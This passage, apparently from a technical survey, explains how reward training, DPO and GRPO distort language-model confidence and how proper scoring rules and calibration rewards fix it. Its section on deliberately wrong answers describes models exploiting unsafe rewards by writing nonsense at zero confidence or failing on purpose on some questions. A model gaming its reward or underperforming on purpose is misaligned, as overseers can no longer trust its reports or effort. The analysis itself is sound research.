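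Where the adapter matched the model closely, the model was well calibrated. The match was poor and calibration error was high in the reasoning cases and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This supports the conjecture, but the evidence comes from only one family of models and one set of questions. The reasoning cases also account for most of the pattern, and they might be miscalibrated for some other reason. The smallest model's result is more informative because it had a poor match and high calibration error without any reasoning.

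### Quiz answers and coin guesses

These results seem to conflict with Wagner and Abend's argument that a prompt asking for a prediction calls for the best guess every time, so the probabilities should concentrate on one answer. In their view, researchers who call this overconfidence are confusing two different quantities. But base models asked direct questions spread their probability across answers in line with how often those answers were right.

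The likely explanation is that five questions followed by correct answers look like a quiz with an answer key, and whoever writes an answer key knows the answers. This is like the case in which every writer has seen the coin and reports the result. The only uncertainty about what the writer will put next is uncertainty about the fact, so the model's probability for the text can also serve as a probability that the answer is right. For a toss that nobody has seen, there is no answer key to imitate, and the text contains people's guesses.

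This also suggests that calibration should fail on questions about common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of such questions, because their theory requires the test questions and answers to resemble the training text. The text that usually follows these questions states a popular error, so a model could predict it perfectly and still be confidently wrong about the world.

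The explanation also depends on the log loss, which later training may replace. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with two versions trained further. One had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, still with the log loss. The other was built from that supervised model using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and does not use a proper loss for predicting text. The base and supervised models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. Because the DPO model started from the supervised one, the comparison suggests that preference training, rather than learning the chat format, is the main cause of the miscalibration.

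## What reward training does to token probabilities

Preference training such as DPO is one of several ways to train a model on people's or programs' evaluations of its answers. In reinforcement learning, the most common alternative, the model writes an answer, a grader gives that answer a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model or a program that checks the solution to a maths problem. Wagner and Abend point out that this reward applies to a single output, not to a probability distribution. The model therefore gets no extra reward for spreading its probability over several answers in the right proportions.

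### Why the optimum is a single answer

Suppose a model can answer a question with A or B. Given everything the model can tell about the question, A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model writes A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The expected reward is a straight line in q, and it is highest at q = 1. With more answers, it is Σ qᵢRᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability of answer i and Rᵢ is that answer's average reward. This is also linear in the probabilities, so moving probability from a worse answer to a better one always raises the expected reward, and the maximum is reached when the best answer has all the probability.

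This expected reward is one minus the expected absolute error from the earlier table of losses, so the probability of 1 that maximizes the reward also minimizes the error. After such training, a probability of 0.99 for A correctly describes how often the model will write A, but the chance that A is right is still 0.6.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, describes what this costs. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of problems, of which 70% have the answer A and 30% have the answer B because of some subtle condition. At the optimum the model never writes B, so it never solves the 30%, and further training has no correct attempts at them to reward. Fan also splits the expected reward on a problem into two parts:

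q(right) = ½[2q(right) − Σ q(a)²] + ½ Σ q(a)²

The part in brackets is a Brier score, written so that higher is better, and it favours honest probabilities. The remaining term is half the chance that two independent samples agree. That term grows whenever probability concentrates on one answer, right or wrong.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives how softmax probabilities change under this kind of training. Its equation implies that, in the example with A and B, the log-odds of A rise at a rate proportional to q(1 − q). The rise slows as q nears 1 but does not stop at 0.6. The paper's claim that collapse doesn't require unequal rewards is only partly right. If two answers tie for best and a third is worse, the likelier of the two does pull ahead, but if all answers earn the same reward, the average update is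 zero.

### The optimum with a penalty for leaving the base model

Engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If pᵢ is the base probability of answer i, and β sets the strength of the penalty, training maximises

Σ qᵢRᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the optimum nothing can be gained by shifting a little probability from one answer to another. The slope must therefore be the same for every answer:

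Rᵢ − β ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − β = constant

Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(Rᵢ/β) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Rⱼ/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation and describes the result as "exponentially tilting" the base model by the reward. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to control theory.

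With two answers, the formula adds (R_A − R_B)/β to the log-odds of A. Suppose the base model gives A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, equal to their chances of being right. The log-odds of A start at 0.405, and the average rewards differ by 0.2. A β of 0.1 adds 2, which raises the probability of A to about 0.92, and a β of 0.05 adds 4, which raises it to about 0.99. The table shows the same calculation for other two-answer questions on which the base probability equals the chance of being right.

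| Base probability | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.992 | 0.9999 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99996 | 0.99999999 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer keeps some probability under any such penalty, and infers that the model cannot collapse. That inference holds only in a technical sense. In the bottom right cell, the other answer has a 10% chance of being right, but the model would write it about once in 80 million attempts.

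If several answers are certain to earn the full reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so they keep the same proportions as in the base model. Real training may not preserve these proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, a small β pushes it towards fewer and fewer of the valid answers.

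### The order survives and the scale does not

The values in each column of the table rise from top to bottom, so a user could still rank these questions by how likely the model is to be right. But the numbers no longer equal that likelihood. Suppose the 0.92 for "Yes" in the Ladoga example came from a model trained to this optimum. The base probability would have been 0.85 if β was 1, 0.60 if β was 0.1, and 0.56 if β was 0.05. The user could recover the base probability only if training had reached the optimum and they knew β and the average rewards, which developers seldom publish.

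Reward training preserves the order of the answers' probabilities only under certain conditions. If raters give A an average score of 0.5 and B 0.6 because B sounds better, although A is more likely to be right, then with β at 0.1, A's probability falls from 0.60 to 0.36 and B becomes the more probable answer.

The order can also change between questions with different numbers of options. Suppose the base model gives 0.50 to each of two answers on one question, and on another gives 0.45 to the top answer and 0.11 to each of five others. If β is 0.1 and the base probabilities match each answer's chance of being right, training leaves the even split at 0.50 but raises the 0.45 to 0.96. The model then looks much surer of the answer that is more likely to be wrong.

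### Rescaling the probabilities with a temperature

The usual correction doesn't require knowing β. An engineer collects questions with known answers, records the model's probabilities, and finds the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on those questions. Dividing the logits by T then corrects the probabilities on new questions. Only T has to be fitted, so a few hundred questions may be enough. Dividing by T also keeps the answers to each question in the same order.

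In the table's β = 0.1 column, a temperature of about 5.9 brings the 0.92 back to 0.60. The same temperature lowers the 0.99996 to 0.85 instead of the correct 0.90, because the reward did not stretch all log-odds by the same factor. A temperature fitted on many questions is a compromise between such errors.

Extreme outputs are common. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Rescaling cannot separate answers that have the same raw confidence. Still, a recalibration method that first transforms the raw confidences brought the average expected calibration error on new questions below 5% on most of the paper's benchmarks. The highest error was 7.4%, on a set of medical questions.

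A fitted temperature works only to the extent that later questions resemble the ones used to fit it. Suppose reward training sharpened a model's answers in mathematics but left its trivia answers calibrated. A temperature of 5.9 fitted on mathematics would turn a well-calibrated 0.90 on a trivia question into 0.59. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) fit temperatures on synthetic documents and warn that these temperatures may not transfer to real documents. They also keep T between 0.25 and 10. Without the lower limit, the best-fitting temperature would go to zero if the model got every calibration question right, and every later probability would become 0 or 1.

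### Evidence from GPT-4 and a smaller model

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, grouped the answer options A to D by the probability the model gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were right. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where probability equals accuracy, but the post-trained model's points did not. The report says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". In a separate set of exams, the two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice questions, which fits a change in the scale of the probabilities better than a change in the model's knowledge.

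The plots don't show which part of post-training worsened calibration, though Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three Mistral models points to preference training. The plots are also for a model from 2023, and developers have published little about calibration since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the reports for nine newer model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. Anyone who wants to use a current model's token probabilities has to measure their calibration first.

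Fan measured this concentration by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 150 steps. On MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, the accuracy of single answers sampled at a temperature of 1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 stayed at 83.6%. The model had mostly learned to give its most likely answer more often. This was a short run on a small model. In Fan's other runs, accuracy improved for different reasons, such as the model learning to stop repeating the problem, so reward training can do more than concentrate probability.

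### How GRPO distorts a proper reward

A strictly proper reward can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm rescales it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and makes responses with a positive result more likely.

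In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on outcomes that involve chance. Their models wrote out a probability and received the log score as a reward, so honest reports had the best expected reward. In a simulation, they sorted 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories and drew each category's true rate of "yes" at random between 0 and 1. A minimal model chose its report from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. Under GRPO, it moved to 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5 and to 0.99 for every category above. The calibration error was 0.24, as expected when categories with an average rate of 0.25 all get a report of 0.01.

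They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO. It was at most 0.04 with each of three alternatives:

- **GRPO without the division** only subtracts the group's average reward.
- **RLOO** subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group.
- **PPO** subtracts an estimate of the expected reward, which a separate model learns.

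All four were right 67% or 68% of the time, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

Dividing by the standard deviation can push reports above the true probability. Suppose the true probability is 0.7, and half the group reports 0.7 while the other half reports 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 scores 0.134 more than 0.7. If it doesn't, 0.8 scores 0.405 less. On average 0.8 loses by 0.028, as it should under a proper rule. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. Reporting 0.8 then gains a fixed amount in 70% of cases and loses the same amount in the other 30%, so training favors it over 0.7. By the same reasoning, training favors 0.9 over 0.8, and the reports climb to 0.99. The linear rule in the REHEARSE experiments was improper for the same reason.

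Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, confirmed the effect on a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which they trained to search for news and forecast events from a prediction market. They compared GRPO with and without the division, using the Brier score as the reward in one pair of runs and the log score in another. In both pairs, the division made the forecasts steadily worse on both scores, but the model's top choice was correct about as often as without it. They also extended the theory to more than two outcomes. In large groups, the division changes the training target to each outcome's true probability divided by the spread of rewards that the group would get under that outcome. In the example above, the target becomes 0.88 instead of 0.7. Their models' forecasts became too extreme, but according to the formula, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from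 one outcome to another.

Many engineers still use the division when they train models to state their confidence, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes in describing methods such as RLCR. Removing the division helps only if the reward is already proper. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best probability for A is 1 with or without the division.

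### Subtracting the probability from the reward

Reward training can keep token probabilities calibrated if the reward depends on the probability itself. Let cₐ be 1 if answer a is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let pₐ be the model's probability for a. The reward for a sampled answer is cₐ − pₐ, which is highest for right answers with low probability and lowest for wrong answers with high probability.

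Antunes and colleagues give a short proof that this works. The usual update, the policy gradient, multiplies the reward by the slope of ln pₐ, written ∇ln pₐ. The model samples answer a with probability pₐ, and pₐ∇ln pₐ equals ∇pₐ, so the average update is

Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ)∇ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ)∇pₐ = −½∇Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

The last expression is minus half the slope of the Brier loss, so raising this reward lowers the Brier loss. In the example with A and B, the average reward is 0.6 − q for writing A and 0.4 − (1 − q), or q − 0.6, for writing B. Both are zero at q = 0.6, so on average training doesn't move q away from that value.

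The proof treats the subtracted pₐ as a fixed number during each update. A system that instead chose q to maximise its average reward, including q's effect on the subtracted term, would settle at 0.55. The engineer must therefore stop the training algorithm from adjusting the model through that term.

The method is simplest when a model chooses from a fixed list of options and the program can read each probability directly. For free text, Fan estimates an answer's probability from how often it appears among the other samples in the group. Subtracting the group's average reward then partly restores the incentive to concentrate probability on one answer. In the example, the optimum rises from 0.60 to about 0.62 with eight samples, and to 1 with two. Fan derives a correction for groups of three or more, but has tested the full method only in simulations.

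*SanSi* (2026) reports that a model choosing among given options had an average calibration error of 0.076 with this reward and 0.093 with ordinary supervised training. The averages cover three training runs with different random seeds, and the error was lower with the reward in every run. Accuracy was about 72% with both methods. These results show that the reward can match supervised training on calibration, but three runs are weak evidence that it is better.

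Antunes and colleagues nevertheless train directly on proper scoring rules when they know the right option, because this reaches the same optimum without the random variation from sampling answers. They recommend the reward when only the result of the chosen action is visible. For example, if a model sends a court letter to the wrong office, the office can report the mistake without knowing where the letter should have gone.

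## How to reward a model for stating its confidence

A model that reasons at length and then answers in free text can state its confidence in the same reply, and engineers can reward that statement along with the answer. Most training and testing ignores the stated confidence, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know".

### Why right-or-wrong grading favors guessing

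Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this grading is one reason language models keep making confident false claims. If a model's best answer is right with probability p, giving it scores p points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 on average. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

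This reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model adds to its guess. "30 September, 1% sure" gets the same reward as "30 September, 100% sure", so the reward doesn't determine which number the model states.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers by a rubric and may give partial credit. On the other nine, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits ignorance, and the researchers doubt that a few extra tests for false claims can offset this. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, adds that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The paper's argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, but it doesn't measure how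 much of the bluffing in real models comes from that grading.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs x points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)x on average, and abstaining still earns 0. For the two to break even at p = t, x must be t/(1 − t). With that penalty, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for 0.75, which doesn't fit its own formula.) A model with a 70% chance of being right gains 0.4 points on average by answering at a threshold of 0.5, but loses 0.2 at 0.75 and 2 at 0.9. The bet on Lake Ladoga had the same form. Winning 2 or losing 3 is equivalent to winning 1 or losing 1.5, the penalty for a threshold of 0.6.

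Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt this scoring and to state t in the instructions for each question, so that developers don't have to guess how cautious to make their models. A single model can then do best at every threshold by answering when its chance of being right is above t and abstaining otherwise. They call this behavioral calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a number. They leave open whether existing models behave this way. The REHEARSE experiments give a reason for doubt, because the models in them seemed not to maximize the points described in their prompts.

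### Averaging over thresholds

One threshold reveals only whether the model's estimate is above or below t. To get a number, an engineer can ask for a confidence c and apply every threshold at once. The answer counts at each threshold up to c, and the model abstains at each threshold above c. If w(t) is the weight of threshold t, a right answer earns f(c) and a wrong one g(c):

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

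g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) · t/(1 − t) dt

The expected score is the weighted sum of the expected scores at the separate thresholds:

∫₀ᶜ w(t) · (p − t)/(1 − t) dt

Raising c includes more thresholds. Those below p add to the total and those above p subtract from it, so the best report is c = p. As in Schervish's form, the rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. The same result appears in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, by Chee Heng Tan and colleagues, the source of the derivative test used earlier.

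With equal weights, w(t) = 1, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). With w(t) = 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². The second rule gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier loss. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, but w(t) falls as t rises because the penalty t/(1 − t) raises the stakes at high thresholds, and the factor 1 − t cancels that increase.

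The choice of weights affects which mistakes are penalized more. If the true probability is 0.7, the Brier-based rule takes off 0.04 for a report of 0.9 and also for one of 0.5. The equal-weight rule takes off 0.13 for 0.9 and only 0.05 for 0.5. An engineer more worried about overconfidence can therefore choose the equal-weight rule, and the best report will still be the true probability. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rules of both kinds, and the rules that penalized overconfidence more heavily generally produced less overconfident models. The exception was a run in which many answers broke the required format.

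### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, arrived at the Brier-based rule directly. In their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, analyzes what might be wrong with the answer, and then states a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the Brier loss of q.

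It isn't obvious that this reward is safe, because a model could reduce its Brier loss by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and saying so. The researchers prove that this doesn't pay. Their theorem says that for any answer the best confidence is its true chance of being right, and that among answers with honest confidences the likeliest to be right earns the most. Both parts follow from writing out the expected reward:

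p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, and the remaining term, p², rises with p. If answer A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, stating confidence honestly earns an average of 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table compares RLCR with other training methods on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions not used in training, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

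| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar sets, accuracy | Unfamiliar sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54% | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

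On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. The model trained for correctness alone nearly always stated a confidence above 90%, and it gave its right answers no higher confidence than its wrong ones. With RLCR, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. That is well above chance but far from reliable, so much of the improvement in calibration came from stating lower numbers overall.

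Giving half a point for abstaining sets a single confidence threshold of 0.5. The model trained with this reward was poorly calibrated when told to state a confidence and not to abstain, which is consistent with the point that training on one threshold teaches a model little about the rest of the confidence scale.

The reward reduced the error more than the written analysis did. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-only model to write one, its error fell only to 0.34. The gain from RLCR varied by model. For OLMo-2-7B, the error was 0.38 with the correctness reward and 0.09 with RLCR, but for Qwen3-8B it was 0.36 and 0.23.

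On the unfamiliar sets, the average gap of 0.21 between confidence and accuracy is still large. Results on single sets can also be misleading. On CommonsenseQA, every method was right about 90% of the time, so the correctness-only model looked well calibrated only because its confidence was between 85% and 100% on every question.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays more

The proof that a scoring rule is proper assumes that the probability p is fixed, but a model that chooses its own answer also chooses p. The forecaster who steered a doctor towards the worse treatment changed p in the same way, to make the outcome easier to predict. A language model can do this by choosing an answer it expects to be wrong, since its own failure is the easiest outcome for it to predict.

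Suppose an engineer doubles the Brier penalty to get better calibration. The expected reward becomes

p(2p − 1) − 2(q − p)²

The best confidence is still p, so the rule is still proper. But a sincere answer with an honest confidence now has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half, while nonsense with confidence 0 gets 0. The table gives the expected reward of a sincere answer with an honest confidence under four rewards, all of which give 0 for nonsense with confidence 0.

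| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier loss | Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | Correctness − log loss | Brier loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

Suppose a model earns 1 for a correct answer, minus the log loss on its stated confidence. A sincere answer then has a higher expected reward than deliberate nonsense given with zero confidence only if the sincere answer's chance of being correct is above about 0.65. If the model is scored on the Brier loss alone, the nonsense scores better on average than any answer that isn't certain to be right.

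A model can also fail on purpose on only some questions. Under the doubled penalty, a model with a 40% chance of being right when it tries has an expected reward of −0.08 if it tries every question and reports 40%. If it tries one question in eight, writes nonsense on the rest and always reports 5%, its expected reward rises to −0.045. It is then right 5% of the time, so its reports are perfectly calibrated. Zero calibration error therefore doesn't show that a model is trying, and anyone who reports calibration after such training should report accuracy too.

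### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid the problem. Suppose a right answer with confidence c gets reward f(c) and a wrong one gets g(c), where f and g are smooth. The reward avoids the problem if and only if it passes the derivative test for a proper rule and, at the lowest possible confidence, is at least as high for a right answer as for a wrong one.

The second condition removes the incentive to fail. An honest model's expected reward changes at the rate f(c) − g(c) as its chance of being right rises, and under a proper rule this difference never decreases as c rises. If the difference isn't negative at the lowest confidence, it isn't negative at any confidence, so a higher chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

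Correctness minus the Brier loss meets this condition, because at a confidence of 0 it gives right and wrong answers the same reward of 0. Doubling the penalty breaks the condition, because at that confidence a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one 0. The log loss fails at any weight if confidences can come arbitrarily close to 0, because the penalty for a right answer then has no limit. An engineer can still use the log loss by giving it a small weight and setting a floor on the confidence, as Tan and colleagues did with a weight of about 0.19 and a floor of about 0.5%.

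They also prove that a reward is safe exactly when it is an average of threshold tests plus one constant for right answers and another for wrong ones, with the constant for right answers at least as large. The scoring Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks and the reward Damani and colleagues used for training therefore belong to the same family.

### What models did under unsafe rewards

To test whether a model learns to exploit the loophole during training, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on several sets of questions. The table gives accuracy on the hardest third of two mathematics sets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs. The easy HotpotQA questions keep both relevant paragraphs, the medium ones keep one, and the hard ones keep neither, so the model has to answer the hard ones from memory.

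| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier loss | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Equal-weight thresholds | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier loss | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
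| Brier loss alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on either the Brier loss or the log loss alone destroyed accuracy in every case. Damani and colleagues got the same result with a larger model they had already trained to answer well. That model ended up writing empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

Under the doubled penalty, the model gave up more often on harder HotpotQA questions. Compared with the correctness-only reward, it lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern because hard questions are the ones where a sincere answer has a negative expected reward. In percentage points, though, accuracy fell most on medium questions. The other datasets don't show the pattern. Accuracy on DeepMath collapsed at every level of difficulty, while accuracy on BigMath barely changed, even on hard questions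 that the model usually got wrong.

So the incentive alone doesn't determine the result of training. In another experiment, Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward that combined correctness with the log loss. The model had to guess the next draw from a distribution over five options after seeing at most five draws. The prompt allowed an answer of −1 with confidence 0, and the model soon gave that answer nearly every time. But their model trained with the same reward on HotpotQA kept an accuracy of 59.5%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size, and Tan and colleagues leave the question to future work.

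A safe reward doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. Both conditions concern only the optimum. The equal-weight rule meets them, but on hard DeepMath questions it left the model almost 13 points less accurate than the correctness-only reward did.

### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Engineers can also apply the confidence reward without using it to train the answer. Damani and colleagues took a model they had trained for correctness and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. ConfTuner's loss also applies only to the confidence numbers.

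In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a system that reads a patient's history and test results, names the most likely of four abdominal diseases, and states its confidence from 0 to 10. They alternated between supervised phases, which taught it to reproduce the diagnosis in the patient's record, and phases that trained its confidence with a log-score reward. That reward alone would favor wrong diagnoses with confidence 0, but the supervised phases presumably kept moving its diagnoses back towards those in the records. Its diagnostic accuracy rose from 75.7% to 81.9%, and its calibration error fell from 0.069 to 0.037.

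### What the trained number estimates

When such training succeeds, the model's stated confidence on questions like those in training estimates how likely the grader is to accept its answer. This can differ from a credence that the answer is correct, because graders make mistakes.

In the HotpotQA training, the grader was a program that accepted only an exact match with the reference answer. If the reference is "Lake Ladoga" and the model writes "Ladoga", the program counts the answer as wrong. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of true answers and 2% of false ones, and the model's answer is true with probability 0.95. The confidence with the highest expected reward is

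0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.761

A reader who took the 76% as the model's credence would be 19 points too low. In general, if a grader accepts a fraction *a* of true answers and a fraction *b* of false ones, a reported confidence *r* corresponds to a probability of truth of (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). The correction works only if *a* and *b* are about the same across questions, and an engineer has to estimate them by checking a sample of grades by hand.

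A lenient grader causes the opposite error. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders may sometimes accept a wrong bluff. A model trained with such a grader earns the most reward by reporting more confidence in persuasive answers than their accuracy warrants. Tan and colleagues list grader noise as a limitation of their method. To reduce such noise, Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly, so an accepted answer is very likely to be true.

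The grader also determines which possibilities a stated confidence covers. Every patient in the clinical system's data had one of four diseases, so a confidence of 8 out of 10 in appendicitis means that the recorded diagnosis is probably appendicitis rather than one of the other three. If a patient had a kidney stone, which is not one of the four, the system could be 80% confident in appendicitis and still be behaving as training rewarded.

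Even with a perfect grader, the reward scores each confidence report separately and never compares reports on rival answers. A model could answer the same question with "Ladoga" at 70% confidence in one conversation and "Onega" at 60% in another, although at most one can be right. Damani and colleagues looked for this by sampling several answers to each question, averaging the confidence reported for each distinct answer, and adding the averages. On HotpotQA, the sums for the RLCR model were close to 1. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 1, though by less than for the model trained on correctness alone. The RLCR model's reports are therefore nearly coherent, as credences must be, on the kind of question used in training, but less coherent elsewhere.

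## Choosing between stated confidence and token probabilities

Most people who need a confidence figure can't retrain the model, but they can choose how to get the figure. For the Ladoga question, the user got 0.92 from the token probabilities, 85% from the model's stated confidence and 70% from repeated answers. These methods require different access to the model, and each depends on choices the user may not notice making.

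### How to take each readout

Reading an answer's token probability requires access to the probabilities from the model's output layer, which providers of closed models often withhold. It is easiest for a multiple-choice question, where a program reads the probabilities of the letters A to D and divides each by their sum.

When an answer has several tokens, researchers also have to choose how to turn the token probabilities into one score. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of "Lake Ladoga" probabilities of 0.5, 0.95 and 0.99. The score is 0.50 if they use only the first token and 0.47 if they multiply all three. Researchers often prefer the geometric mean, here 0.78, because it doesn't penalize long answers. But the geometric mean isn't the probability of any event. If two rival answers each have a first token at 0.5 and a second at 1, both score 0.71. These scores add up to 1.41,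 while coherent credences in rival answers can't add up to more than 1.

An answer's token probability also depends on the text before it. If a model makes a mistake while reasoning and writes that the total is 74, it will probably give "74" a probability near 1 as its final answer. That probability reflects how well the answer fits the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models grade their own answers. The model writes an answer, a new prompt asks whether that answer is true or false, and the experimenter reads the probability of "True". Probability is no longer split among different wordings of the answer, because the only options are "True" and "False". The experimenter decides how many solved examples to include and whether to show the model other answers it has sampled. Both additions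 helped in these tests, and the examples mainly improved calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a finding that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

Sampled agreement needs only the model's text output, but it takes ten or more calls to the model. The experimenter chooses the number of samples, the temperature and the rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing. A stated confidence takes a single call. The experimenter chooses the wording of the request, the scale, how many candidate answers to ask for, and whether the number comes before or after the answer.

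Researchers also have to choose how to score a readout. Besides the expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure is the AUROC, which depends only on ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a readout that ranks them no better than chance scores 0.5. The ECE matters more for estimating how many answers are wrong, and the AUROC for picking out the most doubtful ones.

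### Early results that disagreed

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt labeled the answer options with letters, the largest models' probabilities for those letters were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Replacing one option with "none of the above" clearly worsened both accuracy and calibration.

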